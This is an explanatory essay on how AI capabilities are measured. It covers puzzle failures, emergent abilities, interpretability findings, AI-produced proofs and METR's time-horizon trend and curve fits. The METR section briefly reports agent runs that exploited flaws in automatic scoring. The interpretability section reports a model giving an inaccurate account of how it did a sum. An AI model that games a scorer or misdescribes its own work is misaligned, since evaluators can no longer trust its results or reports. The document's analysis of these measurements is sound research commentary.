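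The Apple team's revised paper drops River Crossing with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi with more than 12 disks. The collapse at smaller sizes remains, and output limits don't explain it. At ten tokens per move, a 12-disk solution fits within the 64,000-token limit. With eight disks, the first illegal move typically came around move 40 of 255, long before a model would have reached that limit. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves, but made about 100 correct moves in a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that large River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web. If so, familiarity mattered more than the number of steps, which a theory based on the number of steps alone would not easily explain.

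The 2025 models had trouble carrying out a long procedure by hand, but within months *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) described a way around this. The system gives each move to a fresh call to a language model, takes a vote among several answers and discards those that look malformed. It solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. At an error rate of one in 10,000 per move, a run of that length without these checks would contain about 105 mistakes. The puzzle suits this method unusually well because every move is short and a simple rule determines it, but the result shows that a system built on next-token prediction can take a million correct steps.

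### Sudden abilities and the choice of score

Larger language models can sometimes do tasks on which smaller ones score near zero. Jason Wei and colleagues collected examples in "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" (2022). They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. On one set of arithmetic problems, versions of GPT-3 scored near zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, when their scores rose sharply.

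Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (2023) that many of the jumps came from the scoring. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns credit only if all ten are right. If the tokens are independent, the score is the per-token accuracy raised to the tenth power.

| Accuracy per token | Whole answer correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
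| 70% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Under all-or-nothing scoring, a model's per-token accuracy can rise from 50% to 70% with almost no visible effect on its score, and the ability can then seem to appear all at once. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct sums, the jump in GPT-3's arithmetic scores became a smooth rise. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing.

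Partial credit isn't always the right choice, though, because one false step invalidates a proof and a program that almost runs is of little use. Wei and colleagues had already noted that a model's underlying predictions can improve steadily while its task scores stay flat, so both papers can be right. Failure on an all-or-nothing test is therefore weak evidence that a somewhat better model will also fail, and scores that stay flat and then climb steeply may look like hyperbolic growth even when the underlying improvement is steady.

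### What researchers found inside the models

Test scores don't reveal how a model reaches its answers, so interpretability researchers study the internal workings of neural networks directly. In "Emergent World Representations" (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They trained it only to predict the next move and never gave it the board or the rules.

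They then trained a second, simpler network, called a probe, to read the state of each square from Othello-GPT's internal activity. The probe was wrong on under 2% of squares, compared with about a quarter when it read from an untrained network. To test whether Othello-GPT used this information, the researchers altered the activity so that it represented a board with one disc's colour flipped. Unlike a table of memorised move sequences, the model then switched to predicting moves that were legal on the altered board, even when no real game could produce that board.

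Anthropic's "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" (2025) studied the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The researchers found that when the model wrote a rhyming couplet, it represented candidate rhymes such as "rabbit" before it began the second line. When they suppressed "rabbit", the line ended in "habit" instead, and when they inserted "green", the model wrote a line leading up to "green". For a sum such as 36 + 59, one pathway estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of carrying the one instead of these two pathways.

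A language model may plan beyond the next word and keep track of more than words, even though it outputs only next-word predictions and pretraining rewards only those. These studies don't show how far such mechanisms extend, because Othello has simple, fixed rules and the Anthropic team got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts it tried. The multiplication studies show that training can also fail to produce the mechanism a task requires.

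### What a model can do without writing anything down

A model plans a rhyme within its layers, where the depth limit applies. Ward, Gould and Woodruff (2026), in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measured how much models can do within that limit by making them answer without a chain of thought. Across 43 benchmarks, they estimated how long people take to answer the questions that a model gets right half the time. The estimate was about three minutes for GPT-5.5, and the figure has doubled roughly every year since 2019.

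That is slower than the seven-month doubling time quoted earlier for software tasks, on which models can reason in writing and use tools. The comparison is rough because the two sets of tasks differ, but it fits the theory's claim that writing lets a model do much more than it can without writing. Unwritten reasoning can still improve under the theory, because larger and better-trained models may be able to solve longer problems that way.

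Newer models are harder to measure. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* had too few long tasks and had to assume how models would do on hypothetical benchmarks with problems lasting 2 to 96 hours. One reader took the estimated range to be 15 to 60 minutes. Even 15 minutes would be more than two doublings above GPT-5.5, but an estimate that depends on hypothetical benchmarks can't show whether the trend has sped up.

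### Simple questions that models still miss

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) looked for failures on questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. They kept only questions that some model had got wrong, so the exam overstates how often models fail at simple things in general. The final set has 136 families of four closely related prompts. Each of 18 models tried every prompt six times, without search or code.

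The researchers care most about consistency. Their strictest score is the probability that a model answers all four prompts in a family correctly on every one of four attempts, for 16 correct answers out of 16.

| Model | Single attempt | All 16 correct | All 16 correct, mathematics and algorithms | All 16 correct, vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |
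| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 46.5% | 4.1% |

All-or-nothing scoring again accounts for much of the gap between the first two columns, but not all the failures are random slips. Retrying hardly helps GPT-6.2 Astra, which scores 97.8% on one attempt and 97.9% when it needs only one success in four, because it misses the same few prompts nearly every time. Averaged over all the models, about half the shortfall comes from prompts a model always fails and half from prompts it sometimes fails.

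A model that fails one prompt tends to solve close variants of it, so these failures usually don't show that an ability is missing. Among the top 12 models, most prompt families with any failure had exactly one troublesome prompt. Yet different models often fail the same one. In one family of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, while the other three versions caused little trouble. Something about particular images causes models from several companies to fail.

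Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of wrong answers to visual perception, mostly misjudged positions and miscounted objects. Extra reasoning helps much less with these errors than with text tasks. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned less, its strict score fell by 42.4 percentage points on mathematics and algorithms but by only 3.1 on vision. This may be because reasoning can't recover a detail that the model failed to extract from the image.

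Unlike the models, people were most accurate on the visual questions and least accurate on mathematics and reasoning, including the logical deductions that models almost always get right. Individual people answered 90.8% of the final set's original prompts correctly, which is below the best models' single-attempt scores. Nobody measured how consistent people are, but if someone's errors were independent at that rate, they would get four prompts in a row right only about 68% of the time. The strict score used for models is therefore a higher standard than "easy for humans".

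Models did worse on a harder visual test. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026), GPT-5.5 solved 9 of 85 problems and Claude Fable 5 solved 3, while three people averaged 96.1%. None of the six models tested could count tangled loops correctly in any of five tries. The six didn't include the newest models in Kelly's table, and vision has been improving quickly. On the strict visual score, GPT-6 Astra got 73.9% and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, got 90.2%.

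### New theorems and unchanged algorithms

Models were solving mathematical problems that had been open for decades while they were still miscounting mugs. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) recalls that people once mocked models for failing to multiply, and links to *Faith and Fate*. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Within a few months, AI systems and people relying heavily on them had solved dozens of open problems, which djbinder considers unprecedented in the history of science.

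Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted only 78 counterexamples (21%) among the 372 results that OpenAI released in a single day in October, the largest batch of results. This doesn't support the idea that AI succeeds mainly by searching for counterexamples, which requires less insight than a general proof.

OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, so its model produced a result on roughly one in eleven. Of those results, 63% were full solutions and another 27% settled special cases. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the proofs and repaired 14 others. An average result took three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. The system did this research even though it usually failed. Its failures did little harm because a mathematician, or a proof-checking program such as Lean, can tell a correct proof from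 a wrong one.

Other fields have changed less evenly. In *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026), the AI evaluation organisation METR looked for breaks in long-running records of discovery. The clearest break was in software security. The maintainers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 6 vulnerabilities in 2025 and 39 in just over seven months of 2026, at least 18 of them found by AI. The number of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited rose much more slowly, so the extra discoveries may be less important on average. METR judged acceleration in mathematics likely but hard to measure, though it did so before most of the autumn's results.

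METR found no clear acceleration in seven records of algorithmic improvement. The chess program Stockfish was still gaining about 50 Elo points a year from better software. In a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, AI had contributed five improvements, but they accounted for a fairly small part of the total progress. METR called this "somewhat of a puzzle", since researchers had reported impressive results from using AI to optimise algorithms. METR suggests that people may have spent less on AI in these areas, that the problems may suit models less well, or that AI companies may be keeping their best discoveries secret.

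### Which predictions lasted

The depth argument has held up best, under the conditions its theorem assumes. Models still need written reasoning for long calculations and do much worse without it. But AI companies can let their models use a scratchpad, so the limit applies only when models work without one.

The prediction that errors would ruin all long answers was wrong. Voting allowed a system to complete a million moves, and models now produce long proofs. But small error rates still make unchecked work unreliable, as the strict scores in *Humanity's First Exam* illustrate.

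GPT-3's multiplication could fairly be described as pattern matching, but that description poorly predicted what its successors could do. Later models still sometimes match patterns. In 8% of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues examined, the model had accepted a false premise or solved the familiar version of a riddle in which the researchers had changed a crucial detail. But pattern matching doesn't confine models to problems that people have already solved, because their proofs of long-open conjectures can't have been copied from a known solution.

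The visual errors come closest to supporting Bender and Koller's argument about an octopus that knew only words, but the fit is loose because current models take in images as well as text. The best models are also closing the gap while still using next-token prediction. The errors give somewhat more support to LeCun's complaint that models lack a fundamental understanding of physical reality, since mistakes about position and direction are among the most common. Neither argument gave reason to expect that the same models would prove the Riemann hypothesis.

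The flat records in algorithms matter more for an intelligence explosion than the miscounted mugs, because finding more efficient algorithms is a large part of AI research. None of the component arguments explains these flat records. A program can check a faster algorithm about as easily as it can check a proof, yet the models have transformed work on proofs and made little difference to the search for faster algorithms.

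## How time horizons are measured and what they show

To estimate the rate of progress, researchers need a scale that can measure both a weak model from 2019 and a strong one from 2026. Most tests can't measure both, because early models score near zero and later ones near 100%. METR instead rates tasks by how long they take people. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%.

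*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time-horizon measure. In a summary of the paper, METR (2025) explained that task length was a sensible choice because AI agents seemed to have more trouble with stringing many steps together than with the skills needed for any single step.

### From tasks to a trend line

METR describes its procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It starts with a collection of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with full instructions and a program that scores the result. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so successful attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. Nguyen and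 Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that a task typically gets about four attempts, and that METR used an expert's estimate for the 29% of tasks that had no valid human times.

METR then connects a model to tools and runs it six times on each task. Staff check for runs that exploited a flaw in the scoring and for runs that were short of tokens. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve to the successes and failures:

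log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β·log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes people t minutes, and log without a subscript is the natural logarithm. A more capable model has a higher α, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At p = 0.5 the left-hand side is zero, so the 50% horizon is the t for which log₂(t) = α/β. At p = 0.8 the left-hand side is log 4, or about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is the t for which log₂(t) = (α − 1.39)/β.

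Suppose a model tries ten tasks of each length, six times each.

| Task length for people | Successes in 60 runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 58 | 97% |
| 4 minutes | 55 | 92% |
| 16 minutes | 46 | 77% |
| 64 minutes | 30 | 50% |
| 256 minutes | 14 | 23% |
| 1,024 minutes | 5 | 8% |

A curve with α = 3.6 and β = 0.6 matches every row to within a percentage point. The 50% horizon is at log₂(t) = 6, or 64 minutes. The 80% horizon is at log₂(t) = 3.69, or about 13 minutes.

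The last step is to regress the logarithm of the horizon on release date, using the models that were at the frontier when they came out. Suppose the 64-minute model comes out in January, a 147-minute model in July and a 512-minute model the following January. Their values of log₂(t) are 6, 7.2 and 9. The best-fitting straight line rises by 3 in twelve months, so the doubling time is four months. A straight line on this scale is an exponential, so the regression assumes exponential growth.

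A time horizon measures how long tasks take people, though it is often misread as the length of time a model can work alone. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length, so a model does not have an even chance on every task at its 50% horizon. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Across 26 AI systems, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the runs had been independent.

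GPT-5 also shows how far apart the two horizons can be. In *tdko's Shortform*, the LessWrong user tdo (2025) listed METR's original estimates as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. If GPT-5 made fatal mistakes at a constant rate per minute of human work, as in LeCun's compounding argument, its 80% horizon would be about 44 minutes. Its fitted success rate falls faster than a constant rate would imply on short tasks and more slowly on long ones, as one would expect if tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty.

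The 80% horizon, though, is calculated from a fitted curve rather than measured separately. In a note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) points out that this curve has only two parameters, so its top and bottom can't be fitted independently. A model that gets better at very long tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon because the fitted curve flattens. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that the published 80% figures are off by an order of magnitude.

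### From minutes to a working week

The seven-month doubling time quoted earlier, equivalent to growth of about 3.3-fold a year, is Kwa and colleagues' measurement for 2019 to early 2025. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the collection from 170 to 228 tasks and more than doubled the number that take people eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. METR had human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest.

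The doubling time since 2019 was about 196 days on both the old and new tasks, though METR hadn't rerun the oldest models and used its earlier estimates for them. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days on the old tasks to 131 on the new ones. For those released since 2024, it fell from 109 days to 89.

Some of the extra speed came from the change of tasks. The original GPT-4's horizon fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. The models came out about 29 months apart, so the implied doubling time between them dropped from 6.2 months to 4.9, although neither model had changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

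| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

All rows but the last show METR's January estimates. In March, METR (2026) reported that fixing a mistake in the curve fitting had lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones. The figure for Opus 4.6 comes from Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) warns against taking it literally. The top of the interval for Opus 4.6 is more than twelve times the bottom. Even if horizons doubled every 3.6 months, they would take over a year to grow that much.

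The interval is so wide because METR was running out of tasks that the best models couldn't do. METR needs a model's failures as well as its successes to estimate where the curve crosses 50%. Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks in the collection that should take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The next month, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still couldn't put an upper limit on the model's abilities.

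On 20 November 2026, METR published an update using longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to figures from The Information, cited in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon grows about tenfold in a year.

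The headline doubling times have fallen from seven months to a little over four and then to 3.6. These figures do not by themselves establish steady acceleration, because they come from different tasks and starting dates. The doubling time under Time Horizon 1.1 was already 89 days, or 2.9 months, for models since 2024. The November figure is therefore strong evidence that fast growth has continued, but much weaker evidence that it is still speeding up.

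### Tasks that need judgement

The November update also included work that a program can't easily score. In one task, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI. Its researchers didn't consider any of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Claude Mythos 5 had shown a similar weakness in June, when METR gave it an open-ended research task and it focused on poorly chosen measures of success.

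One explanation is that reinforcement learning requires a way to check answers. The tasks behind the time-horizon chart are scored automatically, so they favour the kind of work on which training has been most effective. Good's machine would need to choose research directions as well as write code, and it may take months to find out whether such a choice was right.

Models are improving at these tasks, though. METR rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year ago were "clearly below the bar". These ratings can't be converted into a doubling time, because nobody knows how many times better "borderline above" is than "clearly below". METR's Matt Putz expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

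### Errors in the human times

METR's calculation treats the human time for each task as exact, even when it rests on a few attempts or a guess. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty through to the final results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were much less certain. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would make them 2.3 times longer or shorter.

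The doubling time doesn't change if all the human times are off by the same factor, because it depends only on the ratios between horizons. If every human time is too short by a factor of 2.3, every horizon is too short by the same factor, so the trend line is too low but has the right slope. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, this shifts the date at which the trend reaches a given length by only about four months.

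METR averages the times of only the successful human attempts, which introduces a systematic error by leaving out people who worked for hours and failed. When ErnestScribbler accounted for the failures, horizons rose by 28% to 47%. There is probably also an error in the other direction. METR thinks its times are longer than a professional would need in a familiar job, because the people it pays are seeing each project for the first time.

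An error that grows with task length is more serious because it changes the slope. For example, METR may have timed stronger programmers on its harder tasks, and they would finish those tasks faster than the people timed on easy tasks would. If the recorded times therefore doubled only nine times for every ten real doublings of task length, a measured doubling time of seven months would correspond to a real one of 6.3 months. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this bias and has asked METR for the data.

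### Longer tasks that are hardly any harder

Nguyen and Fithian questioned a different assumption, that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They replaced log₂(t) in METR's equation with a flexible curve f:

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β·f(log₂(t))

The data determine the shape of f, which is the same for every AI and never falls. With METR's 228 tasks, f was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere, so half-hour tasks in this collection were hardly harder for an AI than two-minute ones. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The flexible curve also predicted results on tasks held back from the fitting better than the straight line did, on all twelve scores Nguyen and Fithian used.

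A flat stretch like this could make steady progress look like acceleration. Suppose ability rises by one unit every six months, and each doubling of task length adds one unit of difficulty, except between 2 and 32 minutes, where each doubling adds only a quarter of a unit.

| Month | Ability | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30 seconds |
| 6 | 1 | 1 minute |
| 12 | 2 | 2 minutes |
| 18 | 3 | 32 minutes |
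| 24 | 4 | 64 minutes |
| 30 | 5 | 128 minutes |

Between months 12 and 18 the doubling time falls from six months to six weeks, and by month 24 it is back to six months. Someone who stopped measuring at month 18 might fit a hyperbola and predict a singularity, even though ability had risen at the same rate throughout.

This probably doesn't explain the recent growth. The horizon rose from one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 5.3 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 nine months later, doubling every 3.7 months, and all of that rise is above the flat stretch. METR's straight-line formula also smooths over the kink. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted their estimates of ability, α, on a suitable scale, the points almost coincided with METR's published horizons, and matched them more closely than their own corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of ability than of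 task length. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth in it.

The risk is greater for long tasks. Nguyen and Fithian's data stop at about 30 hours, and difficulty may not keep rising at the same rate beyond that. Cotra gives reason to suspect that it won't, because a team can divide a month-long project into parts, whereas one person has to debug a failing test from start to finish. Almost nobody does a year's work as a single unbroken task. METR tries to exclude tasks that split trivially, so it doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task. Most large software projects are harder to split than that, but not indivisible.

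If a month's work is mostly a set of week-long jobs, a model that can do those jobs and keep good notes may manage the month almost as easily. A small gain in ability would then raise the time horizon sharply. The rise would matter in practice because the model could complete longer projects, but it would be poor evidence that AI was improving faster. Cotra doubts that work could ever be divided perfectly. Splitting a six-month project cleanly enough for workers who never see the whole might take two months. One of her colleagues has proposed rating tasks by how long they take a large team, which would give less credit for work that divides easily.

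### Messy work, context and other fields

A two-hour task in METR's collection is one that would take a new hire or a freelancer about two hours. Someone who has worked on the same code for years knows things that aren't in the instructions, and may need much less time. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can do what an experienced employee does in a day.

METR's tasks are also cleaner than most jobs, which involve other people and goals that no program can score. Agents did worse on the messier tasks in the original study, and METR later found that agents' performance dropped substantially when it judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic test. Code can pass every test and still need repairs before it is usable. The gap may be very large on real work. Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that estimates based on METR's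 scale are more than 30 times the 80% horizons that OpenAI and Google report from their own operations.

In other fields, human time can be a poor guide to how hard a task is for AI. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tested agents on operating a computer as an office worker would. Of the tasks that take a skilled person more than two hours, 76% were hard for the agents, but so were 44% of those that take less than half an hour, because even short tasks required the agents to read the screen and respond correctly. A single time horizon describes such results poorly, since a model may fail a ten-minute task and complete a three-hour one.

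METR has found similar exponential trends in several other fields, though the lengths of the horizons differ widely. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A critic of the chart replied in Transformer that these trends don't confirm one another as well as they seem to, because many of the times given for humans to complete the tasks are guesses and AI companies train their models hard for all the tests. If the companies concentrate on tasks with published scores, horizons could rise together in every measured field while unmeasured work improves more slowly.

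## Which curve fits the time-horizon data

METR's regression assumes that horizons grow exponentially, so the doubling time it produces can't show that they do. Testing that assumption requires fitting other curves to the same points. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, METR doesn't use release dates to estimate a model's horizon, so the estimates don't have to fall on a straight line when METR plots them against time.

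### METR's own comparison

The current version of the paper that introduced time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), compares exponential, linear and hyperbolic fits for 12 frontier models from 2019 to early 2025. The exponential fits very well, accounting for at least 96% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon (R² ≥ 0.96). The linear and hyperbolic curves fit poorly.

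GPT-2 had a time horizon of 2 seconds in February 2019, and o3 had one of 110 minutes in April 2025, about 3,300 times as long. By a rough calculation, an exponential curve and a hyperbolic curve that both pass exactly through those two points give very different horizons for GPT-4, which came out in March 2023.

| Curve through GPT-2 and o3 | Horizon for GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Straight line | 73 minutes |
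| Exponential | 7 minutes |
| Hyperbola, q = 6.6 | 2 minutes |
| Hyperbola, q = 2 | 16 seconds |
| Hyperbola, q = 1 | 6 seconds |

The ordinary hyperbola, with q = 1, is nearly flat for years and then rises steeply. To pass through both points, it has to reach infinity about 16 hours after o3's release. It also makes GPT-4's time horizon far too short compared with METR's estimates, which were originally 5.4 minutes and later 3.5 minutes.

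The hyperbola with q = 6.6 does much better. It puts GPT-4 at 2 minutes, within METR's later interval of 1.6 to 6.9 minutes. The larger q is, the more closely a hyperbola can approximate an exponential, so METR's comparison is good evidence against a sharp hyperbola but little evidence for or against a gentle one.

Kwa and colleagues chose not to fit more flexible curves. A double exponential, for example, includes the ordinary exponential as a special case, so it always fits at least as well, and 12 points are too few to show whether its extra parameters describe anything real. They objected to the S-curve for a similar reason. METR warns that until growth slows, small changes in the data can produce very different estimates of the curve's ceiling.

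### A hyperbola that seemed to win

After GPT-5 came out in August 2025, an analysis posted online seemed to overturn METR's result. Its author fitted a hyperbola and an exponential to METR's horizons and reported that the hyperbola fit much better, with a total squared error of 0.209 (at q = 2) against 1.29 for the exponential.

The comparison was unfair because the author fitted the hyperbola to the horizons themselves but the exponential to their logarithms. Suppose a curve gives 2 minutes where the true value is 4 minutes, and 2 hours where it is 4 hours. Both errors are a factor of two, so they are equal on a log scale. On the raw scale, the second error is 60 times as large, and its square is 3,600 times as large. Fitting raw values therefore nearly ignores all but the last few models, while fitting logarithms gives GPT-2 as much weight as GPT-5. The author then judged both curves by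 their raw errors, which favoured the hyperbola because only its fit had minimised them.

A reader refitted both curves in the same way. The exponential fit better on both scales, and the original author agreed and corrected the post.

| Total squared error | Exponential | Hyperbola, q = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both fitted to raw horizons | 0.107 | 0.209 |
| Both fitted to logarithms | 1.29 | 6.9 |

The original results already contained a clue. The hyperbola's error kept falling as q rose, all the way to q = 40. Rearranging q = 1/(p − 1) gives

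p = 1 + 1/q

so q = 40 means p = 1.025, and each doubling is only 1.7% shorter than the last. The best hyperbola was almost an exponential. The author had set such values aside because the corresponding exponents in physics are usually close to 1.

The reader who found the mistake also made a small one, writing that q = 2 describes growth whose percentage rate rises with the square of the horizon. Such growth follows dx/dt = k·x³, which has p = 3 and q = 1/2. A hyperbola with q = 2 has p = 1.5. The error reverses the meaning of q, because larger values describe gentler acceleration and, in the original fits, put the singularity later.

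| q | p | Fitted date of the singularity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 November 2025 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 6 May 2026 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 15 November 2026 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 29 May 2027 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 11 December 2027 |

The first three dates have passed, and none of the following models had an unlimited horizon. Later in November 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, and METR first estimated its horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes. In May 2026, the best model's horizon exceeded 16 hours, the most METR could measure reliably. A month later, however, METR judged the newer Claude Mythos 5 to be roughly on trend and probably unable to automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. In November, METR (2026) wrote that Claude Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to automate AI research fully.

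The hyperbola with q = 3 fit the data well for some time before it failed. The original post gives enough figures to reconstruct that curve. The reader published the parameters of the corrected exponential, which doubles every 4.5 months. Both analysts had data only up to GPT-5.

| Date | Exponential | Hyperbola, q = 3 | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 (GPT-5) | 2.3 hours | 2.3 hours | 2.3 hours |
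| November 2025 (Claude Opus 4.5) | 3.9 hours | 5 hours | 4.8 hours |
| February 2026 (Claude Opus 4.6) | 5.6 hours | 10 hours | about 12 hours |
| 1 October 2026 | 19 hours | 15 working months | no estimate for this date |

In February 2026 the hyperbola seemed to fit better, and its singularity was nine months away. Opus 4.6's result was somewhat inflated by METR's new tasks, on which GPT-5 also scores higher. By November, the best reported horizon was about a working week. That is longer than the exponential predicts, but by then the hyperbola had passed a year of work and reached infinity. A few good predictions from a hyperbola are weak evidence that its singularity will arrive.

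### The case for shrinking doubling times

The main case for faster-than-exponential growth comes from *AI 2027* rather than from curve fitting. Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues published this scenario of rapid AI progress in April 2025. Their accompanying forecast gave equal weight to exponential growth and to a superexponential in which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. One co-author has since accepted that the measurements barely distinguish the two, and defends the superexponential on conceptual grounds.

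If the first doubling takes a time D, all the doublings together take

D + 0.9D + 0.81D + ... = D/(1 − 0.9) = 10D

so the horizon becomes infinite after ten times the first doubling time. This is a hyperbola. Each doubling on a hyperbola takes 1/2^(p−1) times as long as the last, and setting that ratio to 0.9 gives p = 1.152 and q = 6.6. The table starts from a one-hour horizon and a first doubling of six months, and counts 2,000 working hours in a year.

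| Horizon | Every doubling takes 6 months | Each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 32 hours | month 30 | month 25 |
| 6 working months | month 60 | month 39 |
| 520 working years | month 120 | month 53 |
| Infinite | never | month 60 |

One conceptual argument is that later doublings of the time horizon should take less progress than earlier ones, because they may require fewer new skills. To get from one-hour tasks to one-week tasks, a model has to learn to plan, keep notes and notice when an approach has failed. A model that can already manage a one-year project seems to need little more for a two-year project. Cotra's observation that teams can divide long projects into parts supports the same conclusion.

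The argument is plausible, but it doesn't establish how fast the doubling times shrink, so the 10% figure is a judgement. It also doesn't cover work that gets harder with length for other reasons. A ten-year research problem may take that long because nobody has the right idea, and good note-keeping doesn't fix that.

The physicist who blogs as titotal criticized the forecast's mathematics at length in 2025. A superexponential of this kind reaches infinity on almost the same schedule wherever it starts. If the starting horizon in the table were a thousand times shorter, at 3.6 seconds, constant doubling times would delay a horizon of six working months by five years. With shrinking doubling times and the same first doubling time, the delay would be 14 months, and the singularity would still be in month 60. The forecast therefore depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve and very little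 on the measured ability of current models.

Titotal also objected that such curves don't match the past when extended backwards. Whether they match depends on the current doubling time. If o3's horizon was about to double in 4.5 months, and each earlier doubling had taken 11% longer than the next, the climb from GPT-2's 2 seconds would have taken about nine years, but it took six. The curve would fit if the next doubling took about three months, which is close to some of METR's estimates for models since 2024.

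### What an infinite horizon would mean

The other conceptual argument compares AI with people. Given enough time, a skilled person can apparently complete a project of any length, so an AI that matched people at every length should have an infinite time horizon. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if AI will one day match people at everything, its horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. On this argument, an infinite horizon doesn't require infinite ability, since skilled people already have one.

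Critics reply that under METR's definition, any real system's horizon would stay finite. The 50% horizon, given by log₂(t) = α/β, becomes infinite only if β falls to zero, which means that the system is as reliable on a century's work as on an hour's. Any real system makes some mistakes, so its chance of failure grows with the length of the task. If a system succeeds on 99% of tasks that take a million years, it should complete ten of them in a row only about 90% of the time, and 69 in a row about half the time, which puts its 50% horizon at around 69 million years. Exponential growth can also produce horizons this long. A model whose horizon started at one working week and doubled every 3.6 months would get there in under ten years.

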